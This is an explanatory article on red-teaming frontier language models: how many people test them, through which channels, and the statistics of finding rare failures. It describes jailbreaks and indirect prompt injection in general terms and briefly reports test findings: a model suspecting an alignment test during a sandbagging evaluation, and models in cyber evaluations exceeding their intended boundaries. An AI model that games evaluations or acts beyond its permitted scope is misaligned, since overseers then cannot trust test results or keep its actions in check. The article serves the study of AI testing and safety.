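# How many people probe frontier AI models, and whether crowd testing finds failures before deployment

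## What counts as testing a language model, and when it happens

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test new models before releasing them, often with help from people outside the company, and report the tests in a document called a system card. Companies also tend to cite the number of people who took part as evidence that a model is safe to release. Whether a large number of testers found a model's failures before release depends on what they were doing, which version they tested, and when. The total can include someone who asked a new chatbot to plan a holiday and someone who spent a month trying to get weapons advice out of it.

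Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A failure is behaviour that the model's developer meant to prevent or would fix if it knew about it. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The US armed forces used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union. Crowd testing is testing by many people outside the developer, each working mostly on their own, whether or not they are trying to make the model fail.

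Companies and researchers do not agree on what counts as "red teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and the research literature and found no consensus on the activity's scope, its structure or the criteria for judging it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, defines it broadly in *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) limits red teaming to stress-testing particular safeguards. It treats "expert probing", in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate its help in a survey, as a separate kind of testing.

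### Why a language model is hard to test

A tester can check a tax program by working through the boxes on the form, but nobody can list everything to try on a language model. It accepts any text in any language, and many models also take images and files. Feffer and colleagues consider it impossible to understand a model's entire risk surface. Developers often respond by giving testers a broad goal, such as finding anything harmful, in the hope that different people will try different things. But in one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there.

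A model's outputs also vary, because it usually composes an answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random. The same question can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, so one clean result is weak evidence. Testers therefore repeat their attacks and report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This rate means little unless they state what counts as an attempt. If an attack works on 1 message in 100, its success rate per message is 1 per cent, but about 63 per cent of 100-message conversations would contain at least one success if each message were an independent try.

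In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report attempts, retries, time and cost along with the exact set-up: the model, its tools, its safeguards and the software around it. The budget alone can change a result substantially. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit. Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying.

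Some models also seem to notice when they are being tested. The same playbook describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately underperform. GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

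What counts as a failure depends on the product and the company's policies. A graphic murder scene might be a failure in a homework helper but expected in a tool for novelists. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), after a round of red teaming the company has to determine whether each example falls under an existing policy, whether it violates that policy, and whether it calls for a new policy or a change in the model's behaviour. Two companies could therefore receive identical reports and announce different numbers of failures.

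### Three kinds of failure

Red teamers most often look for ways to get past a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse and running a classifier, a second program that blocks certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it much more serious because its user does not have to find a new jailbreak for each request. In all these cases, the person writing the prompt wants the forbidden output, and any victim is someone else.

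A model can behave badly towards ordinary users without any attacker, for example by insulting a group the user belongs to or giving bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. Feffer and colleagues cite discriminatory text among the incidents that first drew attention to the harms of these systems. A skilled jailbreaker may never see these failures, because they occur in conversations a jailbreaker has no reason to start.

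Unauthorised actions by agents are a newer worry. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it can do damage without saying anything objectionable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the extreme cases under "loss of control", the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Milder cases have already occurred during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models in two outside partners' cyber evaluations had gone beyond the test's intended boundaries.

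Sometimes a third party causes the unauthorised action. In prompt injection, an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. The agent's user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, calls this "indirect" prompt injection. The OECD's summary of that taxonomy lists misuse and the security of agents as separate headings.

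A person chatting with a model can run into a jailbreak or an insulting answer. But a tester who wants to see what an agent does with a company's files over six hours has to give it files, tools and that much time to work. A large crowd of people chatting with the model reveals almost nothing about that kind of behavior.

### Who gets access, and when

Testing starts long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment may itself happen in steps, first to invited testers, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. European law has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

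During internal use, the testers are employees, who have the most access to the model. They can try a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) or a raw model that has no safeguards yet. They also use the model for work, often as an agent, which creates risks of its own. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise in internal deployment, often long before release. According to Apollo, until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, so they had no chance to catch anything that went wrong earlier.

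A few outsiders now take part in this stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will assess models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal deployment.

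How much the assessors will see is in dispute. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's complaint seems fair, given that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Even so, the assessors get much more access than most outside testers do.

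Invited testers usually work through an API, a connection that lets software send the model prompts and receive answers, and cannot see the model's internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that such access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. What testers can see varies with the purpose of the test. In a survey reply printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, it gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. Some experts worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful.

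What testers can find depends on which version of the model they test. Testing a model without safeguards shows how much dangerous help it could give, but not whether the finished product will refuse. Testing an early version with unfinished safeguards may reveal gaps that the developer closes before launch, and may miss new gaps in the final version.

Deeper inspection remains rare. "White-box" access lets testers examine a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted this on a closed model, and estimated that the more experimental methods would take over 20 business days. Goodfire's work analysing OpenAI's models during training runs may come close to this kind of external testing.

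Invited testers also accept conditions. Those invited by OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says payment doesn't depend on the results. Readers of a system card therefore see outside findings only after the developer has reviewed them.

In a limited preview, selected customers use a model before the public can. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and planned to admit more over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Preview customers use a nearly finished product for real work, which invited testers seldom have time to do. The company also chooses these customers because it expects them to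 behave well.

After general release, any member of the public can use and test the model, but normally only in its final form, with its safeguards on and its workings hidden. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained the model to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, and asked outside assessors to review the method.

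Developers keep changing models and safeguards after release, and OpenAI says one limit of red teaming is that it captures risks at a single moment. The company turns some of its red teamers' examples into automated tests that it can run again on later versions. These tests are better at catching old failures that return than at finding new ones. The number of people who tested one version is therefore not a count of those who tested the versions released after it.

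### The channels

Some testers probe models as part of their job. Microsoft, for example, had its own specialists in law, security, policy and engineering probe the raw GPT-4 model, and later assembled a larger group to attack Bing Chat, its product built on GPT-4, with the safeguards in place. Other testers are outside experts contracted for their knowledge of a field. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting researchers and professionals in areas such as chemistry, nuclear risk and healthcare to test early versions of GPT-4. Government institutes get access separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists their work among the examples of deeper access.

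Paid crowdworkers need no special background. They sign up through an online platform and attack the model for an hourly wage or a fee per task, as crowdworkers did for Anthropic on an early version of Claude. In a competition, people attack models under common rules and within a time limit. At DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention, attendees took turns attacking models from several companies for a limited time. Organisers of such events may count registrations, which exceed the number of active participants, meaning people who made at least one test attempt.

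A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for reported failures that meet published rules. Hale (2026) reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI runs one for security researchers and raised its rewards in November 2026. The rules determine which failures qualify, so a bounty for flaws in a company's software may not pay for a jailbreak of its model.

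Hobbyists attack released models out of curiosity or for sport, on their own time and without a contract. Feffer and colleagues cite interviews in which Inie and colleagues asked people how and why they attack language models.

Ordinary users are the last channel, and most of them don't know they are testing anything. According to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI looks for misuse and emerging risks in their activity, using classifiers, content review and other manual and automated analysis, and adjusts its defences based on what it learns. A user who gets a bad answer may close the window without reporting it.

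## How many people test deployed models, and who they are

No one has counted all the people who test AI models, though companies publish how many people use their products and some publish how many experts they invited to test one. An estimate has to go group by group, from the roughly one billion people who use a chatbot each week down to the few dozen specialists a developer hires to test a single model. Most of the uncertainty is about the size of the second-largest group, ordinary users who try to make a model fail.

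### Users who probe

ChatGPT has by far the largest audience. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users earlier in 2026, and in July The Next Web reported that the service was close to 1 billion, citing a report of internal company figures (*OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). Adding the users of rival chatbots would count many people more than once, because many use more than one chatbot. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed regular chatbot users in Britain for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* and found that 93 per cent used ChatGPT, 36 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 21 per cent Google's Gemini. Adding those three audiences together would count 100 people as about 150.

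In the same survey, about one in four people who used a chatbot at least weekly (231 of 906) had tried to get one to produce something it had refused, and 117 had tried several times. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, roughly matching the population in age, gender and ethnicity. More than a third used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of those gave usable answers to a longer questionnaire.

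The survey's definition of jailbreaking was very broad. Rewording a request after a refusal was enough to qualify. One respondent, for example, was writing a book, and the chatbot wouldn't describe a gory scene. The question also covered a person's whole history with chatbots rather than the past week. The researchers rewrote the jailbreaking questions after the first three people to try the questionnaire found them unclear. One in four weekly users worldwide would be about 250 million people, and hardly any of them would think of themselves as testers, so the survey result is better read as an upper limit on the number of testers.

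Chat logs can be used to count jailbreak attempts without relying on people's memory. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. It also counted the addresses that sent each of the seven most common jailbreak prompts users had copied from the web. The most widely used prompt came from 531 addresses. The counts for all seven add up to 1,297, but some addresses may have sent more than one of the prompts. So between 1 in 386 and 1 in 158 addresses sent at least one of these jailbreaks.

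This rate has errors in both directions. It misses anyone who wrote their own attack or copied a less popular one. But the service required no account, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public chat services typically attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. Someone who fears losing a ChatGPT account has a reason to use an anonymous service instead.

Many of these users also seem to have been more interested in the output than in testing the model. OpenAI's moderation tool classed 89 per cent of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. One prompt appeared 3,903 times from 211 addresses, an average of about 18 times each, which looks more like regular use than testing.

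A much larger analysis found a higher rate, but it used toxic language as a proxy for jailbreaking. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled 2.2 million public conversations and classed about 5 per cent as jailbreak attempts. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's text scored as toxic, and as a successful attempt if the model's reply did too. This method would count an angry customer swearing at a chatbot as an attacker and miss a polite request for help with a weapon.

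Creo and colleagues also read a sample of conversations from two hacker conventions and from a site where people shared their wildest chats. Most weren't jailbreak attempts. People often asked general knowledge questions or tried to find out what the system could do, even in a group that had gathered to attack models.

Far fewer people publish a jailbreak than try one. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which had 2.3 million member accounts. They found that 147 accounts, or about 1 in 15,600, had posted jailbreak prompts between February and November 2023.

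None of these studies measured the share of users who deliberately look for failures, so any figure for it is an assumption. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 in a given week. With 1 billion weekly users, that makes 100,000 people. With 1.2 billion users it would be 120,000, so the exact size of the audience hardly matters. The share matters enormously:

| Share of 1 billion weekly users | People | Where the share comes from |
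|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | Assumption |
| 1 in 15,600 | about 64,000 | Forum accounts that posted a jailbreak (Shen and colleagues) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Assumption |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | Assumption |
| 1 in 386 to 1 in 158 | 2.6 to 6.3 million | Addresses that pasted a well-known jailbreak within about a year (Zhao and colleagues) |
| 1 in 4 | about 250 million | Users who had ever tried to get round a refusal (Grosse and Ebert) |

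As estimates of how many people want to learn where a model fails, the rows up to 1 million are more plausible than the last two, which include people seeking erotica or rewording a harmless request. The rows up to 1 million still span a hundredfold range. A company that cites "millions of users" as testers is in effect using an estimate near the bottom of the table.

### People who keep at it

Some people keep writing jailbreak prompts for months. Shen and colleagues searched 14 sources, including Reddit, chat servers, prompt-sharing websites and existing collections, for jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 803 accounts that had shared at least one, of which 632 had shared exactly one. Only 28 accounts had refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, producing an average of nine each. The data are almost three years old, and the search covered only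 six chat servers, so the number of committed hobbyists today could easily be several times higher.

HackerOne is a bug bounty platform, a company that runs reward schemes for other firms. It calls its membership "the world's largest community of security researchers" but gives no head count in its annual announcement (HackerOne, 2025). It reports that 1,121 customer programmes included AI in 2025, up 270 per cent in a year, and that its bounties paid out $81 million.

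Neither figure gives the number of people testing frontier models. The $81 million covers every kind of software flaw, and a programme that includes AI may cover only a shop's customer-service bot. A programme can also exist without anyone having tested its AI. Valid reports of prompt injection on the platform rose by 540 per cent, which suggests much more activity, but the increase could come from the same hackers finding more targets.

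The counts of testers chosen by developers are smaller and more certain. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's in-house groups had more than 20 people for the raw model and more than 50 for Bing Chat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly applicants from a public page, to attack one new safeguard. The company asked applicants about their experience with jailbreaking, used Claude 3 Opus to grade their answers for effort, ethics and skill, and admitted those with the highest scores.

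OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, who gave feedback on real uses of the model. The card lists targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology separately, so counting the partners as red-teamers would be a mistake, although some may well have run into failures. Their number also isn't comparable to GPT-4's 41 experts, because the two groups did different jobs and a partner may be a whole company with many people using the model.

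The research field behind much of this work is also small. In September 2025 about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate adds up staff at more than 100 organisations, based on team pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of guesswork. Most of these people don't test released models. Three organisations that specialise in evaluating these models, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, have about 100 technical staff in total.

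People in the field objected that the total was too low. It leaves out university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and many Chinese groups. A research centre listed with 10 staff said it had about 18, and some readers thought the entries for the big developers were much too small. Other errors made the total too high. One organisation appeared twice, and another was listed with 25 staff, although perhaps a quarter of them worked on AI safety. Even if the true total were double the estimate, it would be only a little over 2,000 people, many of whom have never tried to break a model.

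Put together, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Number | Date | Source | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | about 1 billion | July 2026 | The Next Web | Weekly active users of ChatGPT |
| Users who probe | 100,000, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 1 million | 2026 | Assumed share of the row above | People looking for failures in a given week |
| Jailbreak communities | 803 | December 2022 to December 2023 | Shen and colleagues | Accounts that shared at least one jailbreak |
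| Bounty platforms | 1,121 | 2025 | HackerOne | Customer programmes that include AI, with no count of people |
| Invited attackers | 405 | Published 2025 | *Constitutional Classifiers* | Invitations to attack one Anthropic safeguard |
| Early-access partners | nearly 200 | April 2026 | OpenAI | Partners who gave feedback on GPT-5.5 |
| Outside experts | 41 | From August 2022 | Frontier Model Forum | Specialists recruited for GPT-4 |
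| A company's own specialists | more than 50 | After October 2022 | Frontier Model Forum | Microsoft staff who tested Bing Chat |
| Evaluation organisations | about 100 | September 2025 | Estimate from staff pages | Full-time equivalents at three organisations |
| AI safety field | about 1,100 | September 2025 | Estimate from staff pages | Full-time equivalents, including policy staff |

The rows overlap, so their total would be meaningless. Below the second row, the counts of people range from a few dozen to about 1,100. Probably hundreds or low thousands of people spend weeks or months of a year looking for failures in language models. The biggest gap in these counts is the developers' own red teams, since the only numbers here are Microsoft's from the GPT-4 period.

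### Why the counts mislead

A forum's membership is a poor guide to how many people test models. Reddit's forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks had 13,500 member accounts when Shen and colleagues studied it, and 183 of them had posted a jailbreak prompt. The rest may have copied prompts, commented or only read. If only the accounts that posted prompts count as testers, the membership figure is about 74 times too high. Counting everyone who accepts an invitation to a testing programme also overstates the number of testers, because some of them never attack anything.

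The same person can also appear in several counts. Somebody who posts on the Reddit forum may have a HackerOne account, accept an invitation from Anthropic and attend DEF CON. Such overlap is quite likely, because the early community was small. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) held interviews between December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who attacked language models. They recruited them by contacting the most active participants in online discussions and asking each one for more names. They describe the population publishing openly on the subject as "relatively confined".

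Different people may try the same ideas. Inie and colleagues call the activity a team effort because many interviewees took inspiration from one another's prompts. One interviewee, who had written a widely read post about breaking ChatGPT, was anxious to explain that most of its examples came from other people. A developer learns much less from a hundred people trying small variations on the same published prompt than from a hundred separate ideas.

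Some testers are autonomous agents, which submitted more than 560 valid reports in 2025 by HackerOne's count. Of the researchers HackerOne surveyed, 70 per cent used AI tools in their work. A single hacker with good tools may now try more attacks in a night than a room full of volunteers, but would still be counted as one tester.

The largest distortion comes from how unevenly people work. The best evidence is from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's early models. The workers held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. After each message they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers did the conversations in sets of five and could take on as many sets as they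 liked.

Anthropic's 324 workers made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of them made about 80 per cent of the total. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attacks each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The figure of 324 is accurate, but it would mislead anyone who assumed the work was evenly shared.

This work was paid by the piece, which encouraged some people to do a lot of it. But participation was also uneven among unpaid hobbyists. In Shen and colleagues' data, 79 per cent of accounts shared only one jailbreak each, while 28 accounts kept going for months. Participation in other crowd testing is probably not much more even.

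Hours of testing would be a better measure than the number of testers, though still a crude one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with leading biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The crowdworkers could finish at least two sets of conversations an hour, so 300 of them doing one half-hour set each would also add up to 150 hours. That total would not show whether any of them could recognise a dangerous answer in biology.

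Those who publish the counts usually gain from large ones. HackerOne sells access to its hackers, so the size of its community is part of the product. A developer releasing a new model would like the public to hear that many people have tested it. Both can truthfully report the number of members, invitations or partners without saying how many of them made a serious attempt.

### Who they are

Attacking a language model takes no special equipment and little technical training. Inie and colleagues point out that for the first time people can hack a computer system in ordinary language. Their interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist, a game designer, students and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, while others had no education beyond high school. The interviewees'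 employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports more recent interviews with a narrower group of 22 practitioners in eight countries, all with computer science backgrounds and 15 of them PhD students. This partly reflects who was willing to talk, since only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. The researchers had looked for people behind 107 public datasets and code collections, of which 39 came from universities alone and 19 from companies alone. Published research therefore gives a clearer picture of graduate students who red-team than of the professionals who do it inside companies.

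*Organization Matters* (2025) looks more closely at professionals, drawing on interviews with 17 people in China. They included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers who did red teaming alongside other duties, product managers and a crisis management specialist. Of the 15 whose workplaces the paper describes, six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. Red teaming was only part of the job for several of them, which makes it hard to count a company's "red-teamers".

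Pay ranges from nothing for most hobbyists to a full salary. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which came to at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. A few workers from another site, Upwork, got $20 an hour.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) warns that many red-teamers have insecure employment and that the work may harm their mental health, because they spend their days getting models to produce disturbing material and sometimes pose as someone who wants it. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their workers and found no such harm. The workers generally enjoyed the task, but they could choose their topics and stop after five conversations, unlike someone with a daily quota.

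Testers' motives vary less than their jobs. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mostly cited curiosity and fun, and some wanted to make the models safer. None said they wanted to do harm, but people with criminal plans would have been unlikely to agree to a recorded interview. The British users who had tried to get round a refusal were about equally likely to have done so for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get a particular piece of information.

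The volunteers are mostly men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. Women made up 42 per cent of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey but only 26 per cent of those who had tried to get round a refusal. But among the 115 of Anthropic's crowdworkers who answered a demographic survey, 52 per cent were women. Payment may bring in people who would never do this unpaid, but only a third of the workers answered the survey, so the evidence is inconclusive.

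Those crowdworkers were less varied in other respects. All 324 lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered the survey, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic, and none were under 25. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. People from the missing groups might have noticed different failures, especially insults or stereotypes aimed at them.

The gap between testers and users is particularly wide in language. Only 53 per cent of the messages in WildChat were in English, with 13 per cent in Chinese and 12 per cent in Russian, so an English-speaking crowd would have missed nearly half of what that service's users typed. Some testing does cover other languages. For *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built 609 test prompts from conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum. The users had been playing with a social chatbot designed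 to seem human, and some were trying to start a sexual relationship with it or train it to obey them. A tester looking for weapons advice in English would be unlikely to find that kind of failure.

People with deep knowledge of a dangerous subject are even scarcer, and their time is expensive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier red-teaming studies by who took part, and lists nine that used experts in a particular field. OpenAI's 41 outside experts for GPT-4 had to cover 13 areas, or about three people per area.

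## How the number of testers relates to the chance of finding a failure

Each conversation a tester has with a model is another chance to find a failure, so a larger crowd will usually find more failures. How many more depends mostly on how rare the failures are. A few thousand people chatting with a model will almost certainly find a failure that occurs in one in a thousand conversations, but will probably miss one that occurs in one in a million.

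### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Let p be the probability that a given failure occurs in one conversation. The conversation then passes without it with probability 1 − p. If n conversations are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on the others, they all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them shows the failure is therefore:

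1 − (1 − p)^n

A public red-teaming event at DEF CON produced 17,469 conversations, an average of about 7.8 per tester, which gives a realistic value for n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the crowd misses the failure is about 1 in 39 million. If p is 1 in a million, the crowd has a 1.7 per cent chance of seeing the failure, although a billion conversations with the released model would contain about 1,000 cases.

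| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 17,469 conversations show it | Expected cases in 1 billion conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Testers needed at 7.8 conversations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1 million | about 3,000 | about 385 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 100,000 | about 30,000 | about 3,850 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16% | 10,000 | about 300,000 | about 38,500 |
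| 1 in 1 million | 1.7% | 1,000 | about 3 million | about 385,000 |

A failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many testers to find. The rarest failure in the table would take nearly four times the 100,000 people who might be probing chatbots in a given week. A billion conversations is also a small number for released models, since people send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

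The expected number of failures differs from the chance of seeing at least one. Angell and colleagues treat the two as equal in their example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a 1-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would average one harmful answer a day, but about 37 per cent of days would have none, and some would have two or more.

A test that finds no failures still limits how common they are likely to be. If n conversations show no failure of a certain kind, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the upper limit on its rate at 95 per cent confidence. The answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 17,469 conversations, the limit is about 1.7 in 10,000, or 1 conversation in 5,800. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 170,000 failures.

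Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a more cautious version, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 5 per cent, the limit rises to 2.1 in 10,000. They apply it to a single prompt sent repeatedly to a model. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher setting, so testing only the lower setting would have missed the failures at the higher one.

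The chance of finding a failure also depends on how many times testers repeat a question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without jailbreaks. With randomness turned off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. With randomness turned on and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These models are much weaker than frontier models, and an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, but the experiment shows that a model that refuses a request once may still comply when asked again.

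Rewording a request changed the odds even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was just under 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the riskiest paraphrase. The p in the formula is therefore an average over all the ways people might ask, and a tester who uses a safe wording could learn little by repeating it.

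### Testers who differ from users and resemble one another

The formula uses the same p for testers and users, but a failure can be much more common among users than in a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 per cent of conversations in a certain language, and a tenth of users write in that language. The failure then occurs in 1 in 1,000 user conversations, or a million times in a billion. If only 1 in 1,000 test conversations is in that language, the rate among testers is 1 in 100,000, and 17,469 conversations have a 16 per cent chance of including the failure. If no tester writes in that language, the chance is zero regardless of the number of testers.

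The mismatch can also work in the testers' favour. Red-teamers spend their time on attacks that few users attempt, so a jailbreak that comes up once in a million ordinary conversations might come up once in a thousand of theirs. The table would then greatly understate their chance of finding it. However, testers can also see a failure without recognising it, in which case the table overstates their chance. If they recognise a failure only half the time, the effective p is halved and they need twice as many conversations.

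Independence is the other weak assumption. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, because people have favourite topics and favourite tricks. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it by dividing the number of answers by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per tester, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike one tester's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (all the same). With m = 7.8 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 6.8 × 0.2 = 2.36, so the 17,469 conversations are equivalent to about 7,400 independent ones. The limit from the rule of three rises from 1.7 to about 4 in 10,000, and the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure drops from 83 to about 52 per cent. These figures are rough because the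 correction comes from estimating averages rather than finding rare events, and the true ρ could be well above or below 0.2.

The correction also limits how much any one person can contribute. With ρ at 0.2, one person's conversations never count as more than five independent ones (1/ρ), however many they have. One of Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers, with 620 attacks, would count for just under five, and a newcomer with eight attacks for more than three. On this reasoning, a developer should always recruit new people rather than pay the same ones to continue.

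The design effect assumes that a tester's six-hundredth conversation is the same sort of thing as the first. This is reasonable for crowdworkers who repeat the same few ideas, but wrong for a skilled attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal may succeed only on the six-hundredth try, while 600 beginners with one try each might never succeed. The formula works best for failures that people find by chance and worst for those that require planning.

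Different testers may not be independent of each other either. Hobbyists who copy one another's prompts tend to find the same failures, even if each contributes only one conversation.

### Estimating what testers missed

The rule of three applies to a single kind of failure that nobody has seen. After a real test, developers have a list of failures and want to know how many more are missing from it. Biologists faced the same problem when they had caught some of the species in a place and wanted to know how many they had missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on missing species and a later study that applied the idea to Shakespeare. That study used how often each word appears in his works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used in them.

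Both studies relied on the rarest items in the sample. If testers keep running into the same few failures, they have probably found most of what they are likely to meet. If most failures on the list have turned up only once, many more are probably waiting. Here is an invented example in which 1,000 test conversations produced 42 failures of 13 different kinds:

| Times seen | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
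| 15 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |

The missing mass is the total probability of all the failures that testing has not yet found. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that this equals the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. In the example, the estimate is 6/1,000, so about 0.6 per cent of further conversations should reveal a new kind of failure. If users behaved like the testers, a billion conversations would include about 6 million with failures that testing had missed.

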